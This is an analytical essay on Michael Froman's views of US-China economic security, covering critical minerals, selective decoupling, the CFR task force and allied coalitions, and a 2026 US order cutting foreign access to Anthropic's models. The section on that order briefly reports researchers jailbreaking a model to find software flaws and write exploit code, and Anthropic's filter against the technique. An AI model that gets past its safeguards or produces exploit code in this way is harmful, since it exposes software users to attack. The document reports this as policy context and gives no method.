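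In a podcast interview quoted in CFR's *United States and China Agree Trade Truce*, he called China's leverage "fixable", but he thinks fixing it would require years of investment and cooperation among allies. To show how slow this could be, he cites an S&P Global estimate that an average American mine takes almost 29 years to open. That estimate has little relevance to refining, which he has identified as the chokepoint.

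By February 2026 Washington had adopted much of this programme. In *U.S., Allies Aim to Break China's Critical Minerals Dominance*, Froman describes a mineral reserve backed by a $10 billion government loan and a meeting of more than fifty countries on a trade zone with enforceable price floors. He counts over $30 billion in direct federal commitments in six months. He also warns that government stakes in private companies come close to the state capitalism he had criticised Washington for copying from China, and that taxpayers could lose a great deal. He thinks the dependence on China may justify the risk, but leaves open whether the money should go to conventional mines and refineries or to recycling and new methods that might bypass China's advantage.

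### A balance of economic terror

In his autumn 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Froman compared the two countries' position with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. He called the minerals and magnets that China can withhold "probably just the tip of the iceberg". Both governments now know that escalation would hurt them too, so they may have to agree on rules. He said this could ironically become "a force for stability".

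Schneider objected that mutual assured destruction had not made the Cold War calm, since both superpowers kept building new weapons and competing for nuclear superiority. Froman agreed that "the competition doesn't stop". He said deterrence had prevented a direct nuclear exchange, but the rivals had looked for advantage elsewhere, including in proxy wars. He expects the United States and China to go their separate ways in some advanced technologies while both keep their chokepoints. When Schneider asked whether the world would be safer in 2028 if America had more mines and China made better chips, Froman said it was unclear.

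The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weakest on that second question. Deterrence was stable because neither side could protect itself, and in 1972 Washington and Moscow limited missile defences partly to keep it that way. Froman's minerals programme, like a missile defence, is meant to make the United States less vulnerable. If it succeeds, the United States will have less reason to hold back, and China's chip industry is working towards the same freedom. By September 2026 Froman thought that Trump and Xi each believed time was on his side, and that Washington was using the time to reduce its dependence on Chinese inputs. The truce may not last once that dependence ends.

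Economic weapons are also easier to use than nuclear ones, because a government can apply them gradually and then withdraw them. The United States and China both did so in 2025. The balance did not prevent those economic attacks, but it helped end them within months.

After the September 2026 summit, Froman warned that Washington might "pull its punches" on chips for the sake of stability. The November rule was an early test of that warning, with mixed results. Washington closed the remote-access gap the same month Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and five days after the rule took effect, Beijing extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban instead of reinstating the ban in retaliation. But the administration left H200 sales alone. It had also acted during a smuggling scandal, while Congress was preparing to investigate, so the rule is not evidence that it would have risked angering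 Beijing without that pressure.

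## How far should the United States separate from China, and how can it keep its lead?

Froman wants the United States to end its dependence on China for a limited set of vital goods and keep trading in the rest. He doubts it can do this alone, so he wants allies to supply parts, share investment and agree on rules. In June 2026 the Trump administration cut those allies off from Anthropic's most powerful AI models, and Froman warned that they might turn to their own models or to China's.

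### How much more should Americans pay?

For decades, companies put their factories wherever production was most efficient. Froman told ChinaTalk that this often meant China, because of its infrastructure and management as well as its cheap labour. He said this left the United States too dependent on one country. He describes economic security as "proper risk management", with diversification as its first principle. For example, a manufacturer with suppliers in three countries can keep working if one supplier stops selling.

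Safer supply chains nearly always cost more, because companies had already picked the most efficient option. "We ought to be willing to pay something," Froman said. "The question is how much." His answer depends on the product. The United States cannot rely on an adversary for the parts of a missile or an F-16, and it might pay "a fair amount" to have those parts and its semiconductors made at home or by a close ally. He would pay less to have sneakers, T-shirts and socks made in America.

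Froman leaves open how far the United States should separate from China in medicines. *U.S. Economic Security* (2025), a Council on Foreign Relations task force report that he commends but did not write, says the United States depends on China for 80 per cent of the key starting materials for drugs. Losing them would do far more harm than losing sneakers. But the task force also proposes six-month stockpiles of drug ingredients from trusted countries. These would give Americans time to find other suppliers without moving the whole industry, so the United States has to decide what kind of protection to buy as well as how much to spend.

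The case for not restricting clothing imports from China is strong. In *After the Trade War*, Froman cites research finding that cheaper imports bring the poorest American households welfare gains 4.5 times as large as those of the richest. He also writes that Biden's officials doubted that tariffs on Chinese shoes and clothes served either the economy or national security, but kept them for political reasons, not wanting to "reward" Beijing.

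Schneider asked Froman for an equation, and he did not offer one. Ordinary risk management suggests a simple version, in which protection is worth buying if it costs less than the chance of a cut-off multiplied by the damage. Suppose the country had a 5 per cent chance each year of losing a supply, and the loss would cost $10 billion. It could then sensibly pay up to:

0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million a year

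The probability of a supply disruption is hard to estimate when a rival government can deliberately withhold whatever hurts most, because the disruption is then not random like a factory fire.

### Where to draw the line

Froman expects this sorting to produce "selective decoupling", in which the two countries separate in some advanced technologies and trade more normally in the rest. He told ChinaTalk that even at the height of the Cold War, Americans were "buying wheat from the Soviet Union" because wheat was not strategic.

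He had the trade backwards. The Soviet Union was the buyer, most famously in 1972, when it bought a large part of the American wheat harvest. This matters because selling food to a rival does not make the seller depend on that rival for supplies. Politics also disrupted the grain trade. Jimmy Carter suspended large grain sales in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Moscow bought more from other countries.

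The Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" policy was mainly about technology that the United States should not sell. Froman keeps the small yard but would put a product in it for either of two reasons: China must not have it, or the United States would be in danger if China stopped supplying it. An advanced AI chip might belong there for the first reason and a drug ingredient for the second. He told ChinaTalk that Biden's officials had been "pretty selective", but he was more critical in an essay a few months earlier, where he faulted them for not setting limits.

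The second test could make the yard very large, because a modern economy depends on thousands of imported goods. Froman notes that in 2024 a record 95 technical trade regulations at the WTO cited national security, covering products as ordinary as cocoa beans and animal feed.

Schneider objected that economic security is "very nebulous". The Federal Reserve has a target of 2 per cent inflation, but he could find no comparable end state for economic security. Froman pointed him to the task force, which had discussed limiting principles. Schneider replied that its report skipped the basic question and went straight to individual sectors. Froman said the task force had chosen to test the idea on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, where everybody agrees that the United States should lead. That explains the choice of sectors but gives no measure of success. Governments could at least set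 targets for particular goods, such as how many months missile production must be able to continue without Chinese parts.

Schneider also argued that a determined rival will always find another way to apply pressure. He said tariffs had made it hard to find a child's car seat, since apparently they all come from China, and he worried that the United States was running "a marathon" with no realistic end. Froman answered that the country has to start somewhere. He said it should identify its most important dependencies and choose among tariffs, subsidies, investment and regulation to reduce them, relying on allies where it lacks capacity. It could work with Japan and South Korea on shipbuilding and with Finland on icebreakers.

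Froman has the stronger argument, because some levers are more powerful than others. A shortage of car seats would anger parents, but it would not stop production of fighter jets. Removing China's most dangerous levers is worthwhile even if it keeps many others. But Froman agreed with Schneider that what matters is how much politically visible pain China can inflict before American leaders back down, and shortages of consumer goods are an effective way to cause that pain. Securing the supply of missile parts but not car seats may therefore protect the armed forces without making a president much harder to pressure.

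### What would decoupling cost?

Froman does not appear to have estimated the cost of decoupling from China. In *After the Trade War* he cites an estimate by the Peterson Institute for International Economics that American output in 2022 would have been $2.6 trillion lower, or $19,500 per household, without the gains from trade since the Second World War. That estimate covers trade with the whole world, so it does not measure what separation from China would cost.

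*Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (2023), a paper by International Monetary Fund economists, estimates that the long-run cost of fragmented trade would range from 0.2 per cent of world output, if the barriers are limited and economies adjust easily, to almost 7 per cent if the split is severe. If countries also stopped sharing technology, some could lose 8 to 12 per cent. These estimates assume a world dividing into blocs, so the cost of Froman's policy should fall towards the low end if the protected list stays short. Froman says nobody has drawn the line between what to protect and what to leave open, and most of the cost depends on where it is drawn, since the severe case costs about 35 times as much as the mild one.

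Some of the cost also falls on the industries that a country is trying to strengthen. Froman cites the economists Kadee Russ and Lydia Cox on Trump's 2018 steel tariffs, which may have created about 1,000 jobs in steelmaking. More expensive steel and aluminium probably eliminated 75,000 jobs at the manufacturers that use them. Tariffs on chips or circuit boards could do similar damage to companies building AI data centres, which is a reason to prefer subsidies for those parts.

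### Factories at home

Froman cites the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that supports American chip manufacturing, as an example of such a subsidy. He told ChinaTalk that the act began to rebuild American capacity because the country could not depend entirely on Taiwan and China for steps such as packaging, which turns finished silicon into a usable component. The Council on Foreign Relations task force says recent incentives prompted $450 billion of private investment. It expects the American share of the world's leading-edge chip production to rise from 15 per cent in 2024 to 23 per cent by 2030.

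The task force published its report in November 2025. Its chairs were Justin Muzinich, a Treasury official in Trump's first term, Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, and Jim Taiclet, the head of Lockheed Martin. CFR's Jonathan Hillman wrote the report. Froman praises it as "pragmatic" in his foreword, but under CFR's rules the task force alone is responsible for the content.

Its authors think private money is already driving American AI, with $109 billion invested in 2024. They see the main near-term danger in the supply chain and propose about $4.5 billion in public incentives and foreign investment to draw in another $20 billion of private money. Most of that would go to three inputs:

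| Input | Incentives | Expected investment | Jobs supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals for making chips | about $3 billion | up to $17 billion | 15,600 |
| Circuit-board assembly for AI servers | $900 million | $1.6 billion | up to 8,200 |
| Substrates that connect chips to circuit boards | $750 million | over $2 billion | up to 14,000 |

The task force also wants $2.5 billion in government loans to help American companies make circuit boards in countries such as India and Malaysia. These sums are small compared with what AI companies spend on data centres, but some of the expected results are also small. For example, the $900 million for server boards would bring 5 to 10 per cent of world production to the United States. The forecasts are based on McKinsey's analysis of recent investments, so they depend on future investors responding as past ones did.

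Some members' employers could also benefit. Axios' *Government needs to intervene to support tech sector, bipartisan group says* (2025) lists executives from Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Dell, which sells AI servers, among the members. Members took part as individuals, and a subsidy that helps a member's company can still be sound policy. But the conflict is a reason to check the estimates.

The task force says that export controls "can at best slow an adversary, but only temporarily". It found the Bureau of Industry and Security badly short of staff. In 2021 the bureau had 190 enforcement agents and analysts, while American companies made more than 32 million exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The largest fine the bureau had ever imposed, $300 million, was less than the revenue from the illegal sales. The task force recommends hiring technical experts, modernising the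 bureau's data systems, fining violators up to twice their revenue and punishing banks that knowingly help them. After the chip-smuggling revelations of 2026, these look like the task force's most urgent proposals.

The report is more confident than Froman about the value of being first. It warns that being even months behind an adversary whose quantum computer could break common encryption might do significant damage. A month earlier, Froman had asked what a country could really do with a six-month lead in AI. The two views are compatible if a short lead matters most in espionage, but he did not address the difference in his foreword.

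### Coalitions of the willing

Froman's plan for allies covers rules as well as factories. In *After the Trade War*, he proposes "open plurilateralism", in which countries with a shared interest adopt high standards together and admit any other country that will meet them. A country that dislikes a rule can stay out, but it cannot block the others as a WTO member can.

For AI, Froman has in mind a coalition with informal, non-binding rules, modeled on the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates recommendations on financial regulation. Other coalitions could align export controls, limit subsidies or discourage members from buying telecommunications equipment from hostile countries. A small one for semiconductors might include Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. American export controls work poorly without Japan and the Netherlands, which make advanced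 chipmaking machines. Froman does not expect China to join a coalition of this kind with the United States soon.

Persuading countries to join a coalition is difficult. Froman thinks Biden's trade framework for Pacific countries achieved little because it didn't offer them better access to the American market. Tariff threats may win agreement in the short run, but he writes that a lasting coalition has to be in its members' own interest, or they will keep ties with China as a hedge. Since new market-opening deals are not politically feasible, he would offer members preferential access to American universities, research, capital and entrepreneurs.

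Froman leaves this offer vague. Foreigners can already study at American universities and raise money from American investors, so preferential access may mean restricting some of that access for other foreigners. The US government also doesn't own the companies whose technology allies want most. Froman admits that the Trump administration is threatening many of the assets on his list.

Froman saw another problem as early as August 2025, when he wrote in *What Comes After the Trade War* that countries that had tried to depend less on China were considering doing the same with the United States. He wrote that a new system might form "with us, despite us, or around us".

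### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States.

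The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in detail. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

In a column about the order that month, Froman listed three rumoured causes. Anthropic might have shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The administration might have been continuing its quarrel with Anthropic over limits on military use of Claude. Or outside researchers might have "jailbroken" the model (bypassed its safeguards) and used it for potentially dangerous cyber work.

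Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), fits the third explanation. It traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests are right, the order kept allies from using a model because of an ability that China already had.

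Froman thought the exact cause mattered less than the government's lack of a proper legal tool. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, so officials who judged a model dangerous had to rely on "ad hoc legal contortions", using export controls or the "supply chain risk" label that the Pentagon had already applied to Anthropic. He concluded that the government, not companies, would now decide which models and uses are too dangerous. Companies would have few protections against sudden intervention and no way to predict it, which could also unsettle investors, who are betting on rapid adoption of AI.

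The details of the order support him. Export controls depend on who receives a product, but a model that helps criminals break into computers is dangerous in the hands of Americans too. The government used a rule about foreigners, which in theory did nothing about the risk at home, and the result was that everybody lost access to the model. Anthropic wanted a law as well. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

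The order lasted 18 days. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and more help with testing. Bove called the result a "fragile truce", since the government could switch the company's models off again.

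Congress did not close the gap quickly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September.

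### Can allies rely on American AI?

Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, called the order a reversal of Washington's effort to get as many allies as possible to build on American chips, cloud services and models. Froman compared the order with China's control of magnets and Iran's hold on the Strait of Hormuz, because the United States had shown that it could close a chokepoint whenever it liked. Other countries now had to choose between American models they might lose at any time and domestic models or open-source, largely Chinese ones, both of which were slightly less advanced and carried their own risks.

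Froman thought many countries might choose "AI sovereignty over serfdom", even if their own models were worse. The world's AI market could then split, growth could slow, and the United States could lose its chance to define the global system.

The first reactions fit this prediction. The order applied equally to Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, despite their intelligence ties with Washington. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reported that French and German intelligence agencies were partnering with European companies. Within five days of the order, Hsiao's *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (2026) described a worldwide reaction. But governments rarely choose new suppliers in a week, so the order probably strengthened plans that already existed. The alarm in June is also weak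 evidence that customers stayed away after the models came back.

Most allies cannot stop relying on American AI entirely, because the United States has so much of the world's AI computing power and few other countries could train a rival to Fable. They can much more easily hedge by keeping a second model ready. An open-weight Chinese model is an attractive backup because neither Washington nor Beijing can take it back once a government has downloaded it. However, it may contain hidden flaws or political bias, and it needs powerful chips to run.

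Froman's work on minerals gives the best reason to expect allies to hedge against the United States. When China restricted magnets, the United States began spending billions of dollars, with Froman's support, to escape its dependence on Chinese suppliers. Allies have the same reason to protect themselves from Washington. Every backup they build weakens the American chokepoint, so Washington loses leverage by using it. When it did so in June 2026, it gained a better filter for a technique that, by Anthropic's account, exposed nothing unique to the model.

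Washington needs a way to stop a truly dangerous release, and allies may want it to have one. But it damaged trust by acting without warning, without a detailed explanation and without distinguishing Japan from China. American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos. A federal law of the kind Froman wants could give companies clear criteria and a right of appeal, but it would not necessarily protect a hospital in Canada or a bank in Germany. Foreign users like these would need a promise between governments, such as notice before a shutdown and equal treatment when service resumes. Froman's coalitions would be a natural place to make that promise, which would add some of the substance missing from his offer of access to American innovation. He did not make this connection in his June column.
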